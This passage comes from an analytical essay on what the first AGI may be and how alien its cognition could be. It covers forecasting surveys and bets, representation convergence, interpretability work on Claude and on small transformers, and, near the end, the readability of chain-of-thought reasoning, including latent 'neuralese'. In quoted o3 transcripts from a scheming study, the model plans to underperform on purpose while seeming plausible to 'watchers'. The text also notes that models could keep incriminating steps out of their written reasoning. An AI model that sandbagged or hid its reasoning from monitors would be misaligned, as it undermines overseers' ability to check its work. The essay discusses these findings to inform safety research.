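Companies have spent billions of dollars on AI, so one might expect them to have already found any much better method. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies seldom go undiscovered for years after they become possible. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, but these are weak comparisons because nobody was spending billions to find them. His example of the Riemann hypothesis is better, because mathematicians have sought a proof for generations, with a million-dollar prize on offer, and the proof could still turn out to be fairly simple.

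Byrnes's best answer is the human cortex, which shows that there is a powerful learning algorithm we haven't yet discovered. But the cortex is little help in predicting when we will discover it, because it was equally good evidence in 1960.

Another objection is that LLMs will reach superintelligence before any other paradigm gets going. Byrnes disagrees, and thinks we will find out fairly soon. Alexander's formula gives a rough idea of how much the timing matters. Suppose LLMs could reach AGI and would take four years. The chance of a successor to the transformer in that time is 4/13, or 31%. If half of such successors led straight to AGI, something else would arrive first about 15% of the time. Someone who gave LLMs a 50% chance of ever reaching AGI should then give them about a 42% chance of getting there first. Timing lowers the estimate by only about 8 points, so nearly all of the doubt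 is about whether LLMs can reach AGI at all.

LLMs might also invent their own successor. Byrnes doubts it, because he expects them to remain helpful research tools like Google or PyTorch, a programming library for AI. METR estimates that AI assistance accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that LLMs are already more important than that. Still, speeding up work on an existing design is easier than finding a new one. Byrnes also isn't sure he would care if LLMs did make the discovery, since the dangers that concern him begin after the new paradigm appears. But it would matter a lot for forecasting which design comes first, because an LLM that invented its successor might itself count as the first AGI.

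### What researchers told the AAAI

The most widely cited survey on this question comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). A panel of 24 experienced researchers, chaired by AAAI president Francesca Rossi, worked on a report from summer 2024 to spring 2025 (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025) and also surveyed the wider community. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

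*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67% of the survey's 475 respondents worked in academia and 19% in companies. About 53% were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The 76% may not be a share of all 475, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. AAAI (2025) reports that only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body, and warns that this group was self-selected. If the same share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would represent about 112 of 147 people. A majority that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if opinion were evenly split, but people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to answer.

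The Decoder's headline refers to language models, but the survey question covered all current approaches. Gizmodo's headline, *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, is more misleading, because a researcher could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI to be an LLM with a lasting memory. The survey is mainly evidence against the idea that a larger model of today's kind will be AGI. The Decoder reports that more than 60% of respondents also saw a need for symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and facts. This fits Marcus's expectation that AGI will combine deep learning with something else.

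A bigger limitation is that the panel published its report in March 2025, before the large gains on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath. Some respondents would presumably answer differently now. Those who object that LLMs cannot keep learning would have less reason to change their minds, since neither benchmark tests whether they can.

Academics may also see the issue differently from people in AI companies, who work with larger models and have a financial interest in their success. Byrnes guesses that over 95% of people in AI safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence, which is almost the reverse of the AAAI result. If he is roughly right, the answer depends a lot on which experts one asks.

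### The wager between Rush and Frankle

Two researchers have bet on part of the question. Jonathan Frankle bet that on January 1, 2027, "a Transformer-like model" would still hold the best results on most benchmarked natural language processing tasks. Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech, who wrote a well-known guide to the transformer, bet against him. Manifold hosts a prediction market on the bet, *Is attention all you need?*, which reproduces the terms.

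Rush explained his side of the bet in an interview with Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*. He had become interested in S4, a model that handles sequences without attention and resembles a recurrent network in some ways. He had also reviewed five years of transformers for a talk and concluded, with some disappointment, that nothing important in their core structure had changed. He made the bet as an optimist about science, hoping that someone in a small laboratory could still invent something radically new.

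Even so, he told Potts, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Training a very large model requires years of planning, so developers avoid risky changes. Chip designers also build hardware to suit transformers, which makes transformers work better and other architectures harder to try. Both points challenge Alexander's argument that more researchers will keep producing breakthroughs. One trader on Manifold sold a position against the transformer because they expected researchers to largely give up the search for new architectures and concentrate on reinforcement learning.

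With less than three months left, Frankle looks very likely to win, since no leading model is known to have dropped attention altogether. The estimate on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) rose from 72% in October 2024 to 98% a year later, though only 19 people had made forecasts. Manifold's estimate was much lower, at 64% in April 2026. The gap may partly reflect doubts about what counts as "Transformer-like". Rush reportedly accepts a mixture of experts as long as the experts are transformers, but when Potts asked him about diffusion models, Rush said he and Frankle would have to work it out.

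The wager is also a small test of Lindy's law. At the time of the interview, the transformer was a little over five years old and had to last just over four more. By the formula, its chance of doing so was about 55%. Knowing how developers plan and what chips they buy would have justified a higher figure, and Rush's own prediction reflected that.

A win for Frankle would be little evidence about AGI, which could still come from a design that nobody uses for language benchmarks in 2027. If Rush won, LLMs wouldn't necessarily be finished, because a model like S4 can learn from the same text. According to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects a new architecture to bring as large a gain as transformers did over an older kind of recurrent network. Even if he is right, OpenAI could still be selling language models.

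Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* is more directly about AGI. Its estimate fell from 51% in early February 2026 to 44% later that month. To count as a transformer, a model must use attention for most of the mixing of information between positions. Variants that need less compute, such as linear attention, also qualify. A JEPA built from transformers would therefore count even though it isn't a language model, while an LLM without attention would not. So the chance that the first AGI will be a language model could be higher or lower than the market's estimate.

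## How different machine cognition can be from human cognition

Even if we correctly predicted the first AGI's architecture, we wouldn't know how strange its thinking would be. A transformer might reach familiar conclusions by steps that no person would take, and a machine with a brain-like learning algorithm might still form concepts that people lack. People call both possibilities "alien", but the word is uninformative unless they also say what differs from human thinking.

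### Problem, procedure and parts

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing anything that processes information: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Two minds can differ at any one level and match at the others.

Two children with the same kind of brain can solve the same problem, 47 plus 38, by different procedures. One writes the numbers in columns and carries the 1, while the other adds 50 and 38 and takes away 3. A computer chip could follow the column method exactly, with transistors in place of neurons. The problem can also change while the procedure and the chip stay the same. If a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scoring rule, the program examines moves as before but plays to lose.

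The levels constrain one another a little. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain that recognises a face in half a second can't have gone through millions of steps one after another. Harder problems also tend to have fewer workable solutions. But the most visible difference between a person and a data centre is what they are made of, and that is a poor guide to how either will behave. An AI's goals belong to the level of the problem, and where they would come from is a separate question.

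### The space of possible minds

Writers on AI often picture these differences as a space in which every kind of mind has a position. The philosopher Aaron Sloman's *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984) argued against drawing a single line between things with minds and things without them. Sloman wanted researchers to compare the skills that different minds combine and the designs that produce them. The science writer Philip Ball (2022) explains that Sloman wanted this work to draw on studies of animals as well as AI. Murray Shanahan's *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) also includes extraterrestrials and creatures that could have evolved on Earth but never did.

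Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as a piece of software and concludes that there are infinitely many possible minds. In his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, considered only minds whose design fits into a trillion bits, which still leaves two to the power of a trillion designs. Any one of these could disprove a claim that all such minds share some trait, or prove a claim that at least one of them has it. Human minds occupy a tiny dot in the space of possible minds, so he warned against assuming that an AI would share any particular human trait.

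Yudkowsky's argument is sound as a warning about what is possible, but it doesn't establish what is likely, because developers don't pick designs at random. Similarly, almost no books are gibberish, even though almost every possible string of a million letters is. How alien machine minds are likely to be depends on how far training narrows the range of possible minds and whether those that remain are similar to ours.

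*The space of minds*, a 2025 post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compares the pressures that shape animals and LLMs. Karpathy lists survival, reproduction and life in groups as the main pressures on animals. LLMs learn first to imitate human text, then to collect rewards on tasks, and then to please enough users to do well in commercial tests. An animal that fails at one essential task may die, so evolution selects for all-round competence. A model that can't count the letters in "strawberry" faces no comparable penalty, which Karpathy thinks helps to explain why LLMs' abilities are so uneven. He calls LLMs humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but adds that human writing still keeps them close to us.

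Others think that last point matters most. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), described future machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit our culture instead of our genes. Jacob Cannell has developed a modern version of this idea in essays on the forum LessWrong. He argues that the brain and deep neural networks are both general-purpose learners, and that what they become depends mainly on what they learn from. Because AI systems learn from a vast record of human thought, he expects their minds to be far more like ours than Yudkowsky does.

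Cannell's argument depends heavily on the source of the training signal. It applies well to pretraining and less well to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and it would hardly apply to an agent that learned from its own sensors. It also moves quickly from what a system learns to say to how the system works inside, a step researchers can now test directly.

### Do networks converge on the same picture of the world?

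Minds that learn from different data might still be alike, partly because they learn about the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On their view, photographs and sentences are like two sets of shadows, and a good enough learner could work out the same underlying reality from either.

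A network represents a picture or a sentence as a vector. Each network has its own coordinates, so comparing two networks' vectors number by number would be meaningless. Huh and colleagues compared which items each network places close together. They used 1,024 picture-caption pairs from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the ten pictures nearest to its picture according to a vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption according to a language model, then counted how many pairs had both their picture and their caption on these lists. The score is the average count divided by ten.

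Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more closely with vision models, even though the language models had learned from text alone. The highest scores were about 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 and perfect agreement would give 1. The researchers leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks were more alike than the weak ones.

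"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks might develop similar representations. Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for every task. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, which makes them more likely to arrive at the same one.

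Their mathematical argument starts from how often things occur together. Suppose that forks appear in 5% of scenes, knives in 5%, and both in 2%. If the two were unrelated, they would share only 0.25% of scenes, so they occur together eight times as often as chance predicts. One common kind of training makes the similarity between two items, a and b, match the logarithm of this ratio:

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

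The ratio is a property of the scenes, so a network that learns from photographs and one that learns from descriptions should arrive at the same similarities. Huh and colleagues found something close to this for colours. Statistics from text and from images produced roughly the same arrangement of colours, and that arrangement resembled human colour perception.

The proof holds only if every scene has exactly one photograph and exactly one description, and neither loses any information. Real data doesn't meet these conditions. Many captions would suit the same picture, and Huh and colleagues themselves ask how an image could express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

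### How much of the convergence survives

Some of the early evidence came from statistical artefacts. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that larger networks have longer vectors, and that some measures score long vectors as similar even when the numbers in them are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score well by luck.

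To correct for both problems, they repeatedly shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions. They then counted only the similarity above a threshold that shuffled data rarely reaches. If that threshold is 0.30 and the real pairs score 0.44, the corrected score is

(0.44 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.20.

One widely used measure compares the overall geometry of two networks. The correction reduced its correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the measure based on nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more similar in which items they represent as neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

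*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious problem: vision and language models share fewer nearest neighbours as the collection grows. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be some other vehicle because nothing closer is available. In a much larger collection, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million items, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. An overlap of 0.008 means about one shared neighbour for every 12 items tested.

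A larger collection makes the test stricter, so some drop in scores was inevitable. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 under the same conditions. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when the neighbourhood grew with the collection to always cover the nearest 1%. The two kinds of network therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction is probably about broad categories too.

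Richer descriptions closed only part of the gap. On a set of labelled photographs, Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions helped until they reached 100 to 250 words. Even then, when language and vision models were compared on how similar they judged each picture to be to every other, their agreement was only 51–58% of that between two vision models. The division between broad agreement and detailed disagreement isn't entirely clean, since the same measure reached 77–85% for pictures within a single category. Koepke and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, the world as a particular animal perceives it. A tick's world consists largely of warmth and a bat's of echoes, and the two overlap only in part.

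How a network learns could matter as well as its data. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity two separately trained networks reliably show. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures whose results held up after correction compare different things from the measures whose results did not, so the contrast isn't simply between local and global agreement.

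Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that two networks have the same concept. Suppose a pattern appears in a network whenever the network is shown a horse, and also when it is shown a cow on a dark night. The pattern might mean "horse", with occasional mistakes, or it might mean "horse, or cow in the dark". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't resolve it and that researchers should look at how a network uses its representations in a task.

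### Comparisons with the brain

If networks converge on a model of reality, the human brain might have converged on it too. Researchers test this by having volunteers read sentences while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity. They run the same sentences through a language model and fit a formula that predicts each brain response from the model's internal activity. They then test the formula on sentences they left out of the fitting. Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models this way in *The neural architecture of language* (2021). They estimated that, after accounting for noise in the recordings, the best models predicted nearly all of the variation in brain responses to sentences.

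That figure is much less impressive than it sounds. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi et al., 2024) reanalysed the same datasets and found that, when they were split at random into training and test sets, a simple measure of closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. Recordings made close together in time resemble each other, whatever the person is reading, and a random split puts neighbouring recordings in both sets. Gröger and colleagues also cite work showing that formulas with very many inputs can inflate the apparent match, and that the choice of measure can change which models look most like a brain.

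Averages also hide differences between items. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how much vision models agree about each picture. Its researchers could raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models by selecting pictures according to that measure.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) suggests a more demanding test. If brains share the same ideal representation, anything that pushes models towards it should also make them more like brains. This would be better evidence than a high score from one model, but the similarity could still have a simpler explanation, since both the volunteers in these studies and the models have been exposed to large amounts of human language.

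### A workspace inside Claude

Researchers can learn little about the procedure from matching patterns of activity, but they can learn more by intervening in a model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for a structure that some neuroscientists believe the brain has. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing happens in specialised systems outside awareness, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many systems can use it for reasoning and speech.

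To search for something similar, Gurnee and colleagues developed a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer of the model, they calculated how a small change in the activity there affects the activity in the final layer, from which the model produces words:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

where h is the vector of activity. They averaged over 1,000 prompts to find what the model is ready to say in general, whether or not it says it in a particular case. The result assigns a direction in each layer to every token in the model's vocabulary, so researchers can read off which words are active and exchange one for another.

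In one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" became active in the model's middle layers, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials. In another test, the researchers made a similar swap while the model read a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French". The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so routine text production evidently did not depend on the word they had replaced.

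About 25 words were active at a time, and they accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. When the researchers suppressed the most active words across a wide band of layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step. Accuracy barely changed on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text is positive or negative.

Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, responded with colleagues at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They call the finding a landmark and stress that nobody designed the model to have such a structure. They also note that the brain keeps a thought active by passing signals round in loops, which the model largely lacks, and that the model has no body and no lasting memory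 of events. Another difference they list is that human working memory holds three or four items, well below the 25 words active in Claude, although many of those words belong together and seem to form around six coherent ideas. In Marr's terms, part of the model's procedure resembles the brain's, but the two systems are made of very different parts. In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the results on an open model.

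The method can't show that everything in the model's reasoning is familiar, though. It finds directions that correspond to tokens in the vocabulary, so it would miss any concept that doesn't already have a human name, or part of one. Over 90% of the variation lies outside the workspace, although much of this seems to be grammar and bookkeeping. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that the lens captures the workspace only approximately and incompletely.

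### Adding by rotation

The clearest evidence that a machine can use an unfamiliar procedure comes from simple arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo a prime number, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by the prime. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studies the same task with the prime 113, so 100 + 30 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. The training data contained only problems and their answers, with no working.

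At first they memorised the examples, and only later did they learn a method that worked on new sums. Nanda and colleagues reconstructed that method. It treats each number as an angle on a circle. If 113 steps make one full turn, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 30 becomes 95.6 degrees. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes how the network then combines the two angles, x and y, with the identity

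cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one for the sine. In this example, the cosine of the combined angle is 0.750 × (−0.097) − (−0.661) × 0.995 ≈ 0.585. The total is 414.2 degrees, or 54.2 degrees after a full turn, and 17 steps of 3.19 degrees also make 54.2 degrees.

The network gives each candidate answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the numbers in the sum and w is the size of one step (*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, 2024). The cosine is 1 for the right answer and 0.998 for 18, which is one small step away, so a single circle barely separates the two. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles with steps of different sizes. The table shows what happens if a second circle goes round 50 times in 113 steps.

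| Candidate | Circle with 1 turn | Circle with 50 turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 18 | 1.00 | −0.94 | 0.06 |
| 19 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.74 |

The second circle rules out 18 but not 19, so more circles are useful. The networks used between three and eight frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

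Schoolchildren don't add this way, but people can understand the method. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) summarizes it as representing numbers as rotations and combining the rotations. The hour hand of a clock does the same when it moves from ten o'clock to three in five hours, and researchers later named the algorithm "Clock". It was unfamiliar mainly because nobody had expected it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes that different training settings can lead to quite different mechanisms for the same task, although it argues that a more abstract algorithm unites them.

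### How Claude adds and how it explains its answer

These small networks had no human working to copy, but Claude learned a different method even after reading many explanations of how to carry the 1. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the total as about 92, while another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described the school method, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries over.

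This is a problem for the simplest version of the "mind children" argument. Human text taught the model what people say about addition, but the need to predict the right answer shaped how the model adds, so its explanation doesn't match its method. But people's accounts of their own thinking are also unreliable. Dehaene and colleagues compare Claude's explanation with experiments in which people confidently justify choices they never made. Someone who "just knows" that 36 and 59 make 95 might not be able to describe what her brain did either.

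The way a model works through more complicated sums looks more familiar. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in successive layers, in the order a person would calculate them. A model can therefore follow a recognisable sequence of steps even if it carries out each step in an unfamiliar way. Knowing the sequence may be more useful for predicting the model's answers than knowing how it carries out each step.

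### Chess concepts that experts had not learned

AlphaZero offers a better test of whether an AI would share our concepts, because it learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network and found many, including piece value and king safety. This is evidence that a learner facing the same problem as people can arrive at human concepts without human data.

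But not all of AlphaZero's concepts were familiar. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for new ones by searching for directions in the network's activity that distinguished the line of play AlphaZero rated best from weaker alternatives. They kept the directions that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games and that another network could learn from examples.

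In the final test, four grandmasters looked for the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions of the same kind. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often than before, though nobody had explained the concepts to them in words. The sample is small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions, but the result suggests that people can learn at least some concepts that no human had taught or named.

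The AlphaZero study doesn't show how many of the program's concepts people could learn, because the researchers selected ones that seemed teachable. The players and the program also shared the rules of chess. A grandmaster who doesn't understand a move can play on from the position and see what happens. Testing a new concept in economics or biology this way might take years.

### What shared data can explain

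People supplied most of the data behind the similarities between networks. They wrote the text used to train language models and took the photographs used to train vision models, usually with the interesting object in the middle. Koepke and colleagues would expect broad agreement between the two kinds of model because their internet data overlaps. Huh and colleagues add that researchers may also contribute to the similarities, because they often try to build systems that reason like people and may abandon those that don't.

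Vision and language models may share broad categories because both learn from data produced by people, or because some categories are useful to almost any learner. Dogs move, eat and reproduce, and trees stay in place, regardless of who observes them. It is hard to tell which explanation is right by studying current models, because both predict the same agreement. A better experiment would compare two vision models of the same size, one trained on people's photographs and the other on footage from cameras that nobody had aimed. If the second model still agreed with language models about broad categories, the shared-data explanation would be much weaker.

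Shared data seems to explain more of the similarity between human and machine cognition in language and everyday categories than in chess, where AlphaZero was given only the rules. Its role is harder to judge for the workspace. Claude might have learned to reason in steps from text in which people do so, or a shared workspace might be an efficient way to organise flexible reasoning, as Dehaene and colleagues believe. Finding a similar structure in a capable system trained without human text would support their view.

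An AGI that learned from little human text would still have to deal with objects, causes and other agents, so it would probably have concepts for them. Huh and colleagues' argument about multiple tasks suggests that a general system should converge more than a narrow one, since its concepts have to work in more situations. But this would bring its concepts closer to ours only if its situations were like ours. People find "chair" a useful category because they sit, but a machine that had only moved freight might group chairs with crates of the same weight. It would also have little use for the concepts of an insult or a weekend until it had to predict what people do.

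Such a system could learn human concepts later and understand them without organising its own thinking around them, much as a zoologist can understand what a scent mark means to a wolf. Byrnes's brain-like AGI could understand human concepts in this way even after reading the whole internet, since it would learn from text without imitating it. The agents that Silver and Sutton describe could develop categories suited to sensors that people don't have.

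Agreement between two systems on familiar examples may also be weak evidence that they agree on unusual ones. Vision models can sort ordinary photographs into human categories and still misjudge an image after changes too small for a person to notice. If an AGI were trained on little human data, its broad categories would be the easiest to check and the most likely to match human ones. The boundaries between categories would be harder to check, because testers would have to think of cases that they and the AGI would classify differently.

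## Whether future systems will reason in human language

It would be easier to see where an AGI's concepts differ from ours if it explained its thinking in words as it worked. Today's LLMs do this to a large extent. Before answering a hard question, they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which people and monitoring software can read. Other designs would not do this by default, since a JEPA planner compares vectors and Byrnes's brain-like AGI would plan in a learned world model. LLM reasoning could also become unreadable, either because developers let the models reason in vectors or because the words they write gradually lose their ordinary meanings.

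### Why models write out their reasoning

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, even when attention draws on previous positions. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concludes that any long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

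A model with 100 layers needs at least ten passes to work through a 1,000-step plan if each step takes one layer and depends on the step before. It therefore has to write down something useful at least nine times along the way. But Claude can add 36 and 59 in a single pass. If it then explains that it carried the 1, the explanation can be wrong without affecting the answer, because Claude didn't use it to compute the sum.

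*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) compares versions of GPT-2, a small early LLM, trained with and without written reasoning. On grade-school maths problems, the version that wrote out its steps scored 42.9% and the other 16.5%. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles, the scores were 77.5% and 76.7%. Writing out the steps evidently helped a lot on the maths problems and hardly at all on the puzzles.

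Korbak and colleagues warn that even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning, harmless steps could appear in the text while the incriminating ones stay inside the network. Some harmful actions may also need so little reasoning that the model doesn't have to write any down. A model could in principle give its words private meanings, but the researchers expect pretraining on human text to leave it strongly inclined to use words as people do.

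### Reasoning in vectors

Hao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed a way for an LLM to reason without writing. They called it Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". An ordinary LLM uses the final vector of each pass, h, only to choose a token, and begins the next pass with that token's own input vector. Coconut leaves out the token and uses h itself as the next input. In the notation of *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026),

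eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

where e is the next input and g is either a learned transformation or, as in Coconut, no change at all. After a set number of these passes, the model switches back to words and writes its answer.

Coconut learns to reason in vectors by training on written solutions. At first, every step is in words. Vectors then replace the first step, then the first two, and so on. Training scores only the words that remain, so a vector only has to help predict them and doesn't have to encode the sentence it replaced.

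| Version of GPT-2 | Maths problems | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| No reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training, with blank "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut without the gradual training | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to a kind of search, in which a vector can keep several paths open where a written word would commit the model to one. In one puzzle, the model first gave its top-ranked branch a probability of 33%, then gave a different branch 87%. But the version with pause tokens did almost as well, although a blank token can't carry the results of a search back to the first layer. Most of the improvement on the puzzles therefore seems to come from the gradual training. The vectors did help on the maths problems, where they beat the pause tokens by 10 points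 but fell about 9 points short of written reasoning.

Later methods keep closer to language or learn more directly from it. Soft Thinking feeds a mixture of token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, back into the model (*Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, 2026). CODI trains a model to match the internal activity of another that reasons in words (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the strongest claims, reporting a method that outperformed both written reasoning and earlier latent methods. Compared with strong latent methods, it improved accuracy by 9.5% and shortened the reasoning by 27.2%.

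It isn't clear that these gains would carry over to frontier models. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes that most studies have used small models. It counts 8 billion parameters as large, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 200 times as many.

Reasoning in vectors may still be readable. When Hao and colleagues translated a vector from a maths problem into its most likely tokens, they found possible intermediate results of the calculation. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* likewise argues that such vectors have meanings that researchers can identify and change. But these vectors had replaced steps that people could read, and vectors shaped by long training on reward alone might be much harder to translate.

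### How much a vector can hold

The main attraction of vectors is their capacity. A vocabulary of 131,072 tokens contains 2¹⁷ choices, so one token carries at most

log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits.

A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits.

That is about 3,855 times as much, but the model could use only a small part of it, because the last digits of each number barely affect the next pass and many of the numbers vary together. A network also has to learn to read what it stores, and training doesn't reward it for distinguishing vectors that lead to the same answer.

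Research on Claude's workspace found about 25 words active at a time. As a rough illustration, a vector that passed on any 25 words from this vocabulary would carry about 340 bits. That is as much as 20 tokens could carry, but only half a percent of the vector's nominal capacity.

Reasoning in written tokens is also less restrictive than the figure of 17 bits suggests, because attention still gives later passes access to much of what the network computed at earlier positions. Information has to go through the token only to get from the last layer back to the first. But most tokens carry far less than 17 bits. A word that the model was already 90% certain to write carries only 0.15 bits. Vectors probably have an advantage, but these figures don't show how large it is.

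### Looped layers in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has already adopted a limited form of hidden reasoning. In September 2026, The Information reported that part of GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer. Such a model runs its data through the same block of layers several times without producing any text in between, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*. Scott Alexander gives an example in *The Specter Of Neuralese* ("neuralese" means reasoning in vectors that people can't read). If a four-layer model runs layers 2 and 3 three times, the data pass through eight layers in all: 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4.

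Coconut can replace a whole series of written steps with vectors. A model with a limited loop still writes a chain of thought, because the loop ends before the next token, but it can do more computation between tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. For the 1,000-step plan, doubling the depth from 100 layers to 200 would reduce the minimum number of written notes from nine to four. Alexander points out that a developer could get the same effect from an ordinary transformer with twice as many layers, which would probably attract much less attention.

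*What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, as saying that if the report was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and extend it until the written reasoning disappeared. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed using it, although Mynet got that claim through two other outlets.

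### When familiar words lose their meaning

A model's reasoning could also become hard to follow even if the model still writes out every step. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards correct answers, whether or not people can follow the steps that led to them.

The best-known examples come from a 2025 study of scheming by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes several transcripts of OpenAI's o3. In one, o3 plans to do badly on purpose while seeming plausible to "watchers", apparently its word for people who might check its work. Another includes the line "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In a third, o3 keeps repeating "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim", writes "Ok I'm going insane", and then returns to the task. According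 to *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, people online call this way of writing "Thinkish".

1a3orn sets out six possible explanations, which could all be partly true:

| Explanation | What the odd words would do | What we should then find |
|---|---|---|
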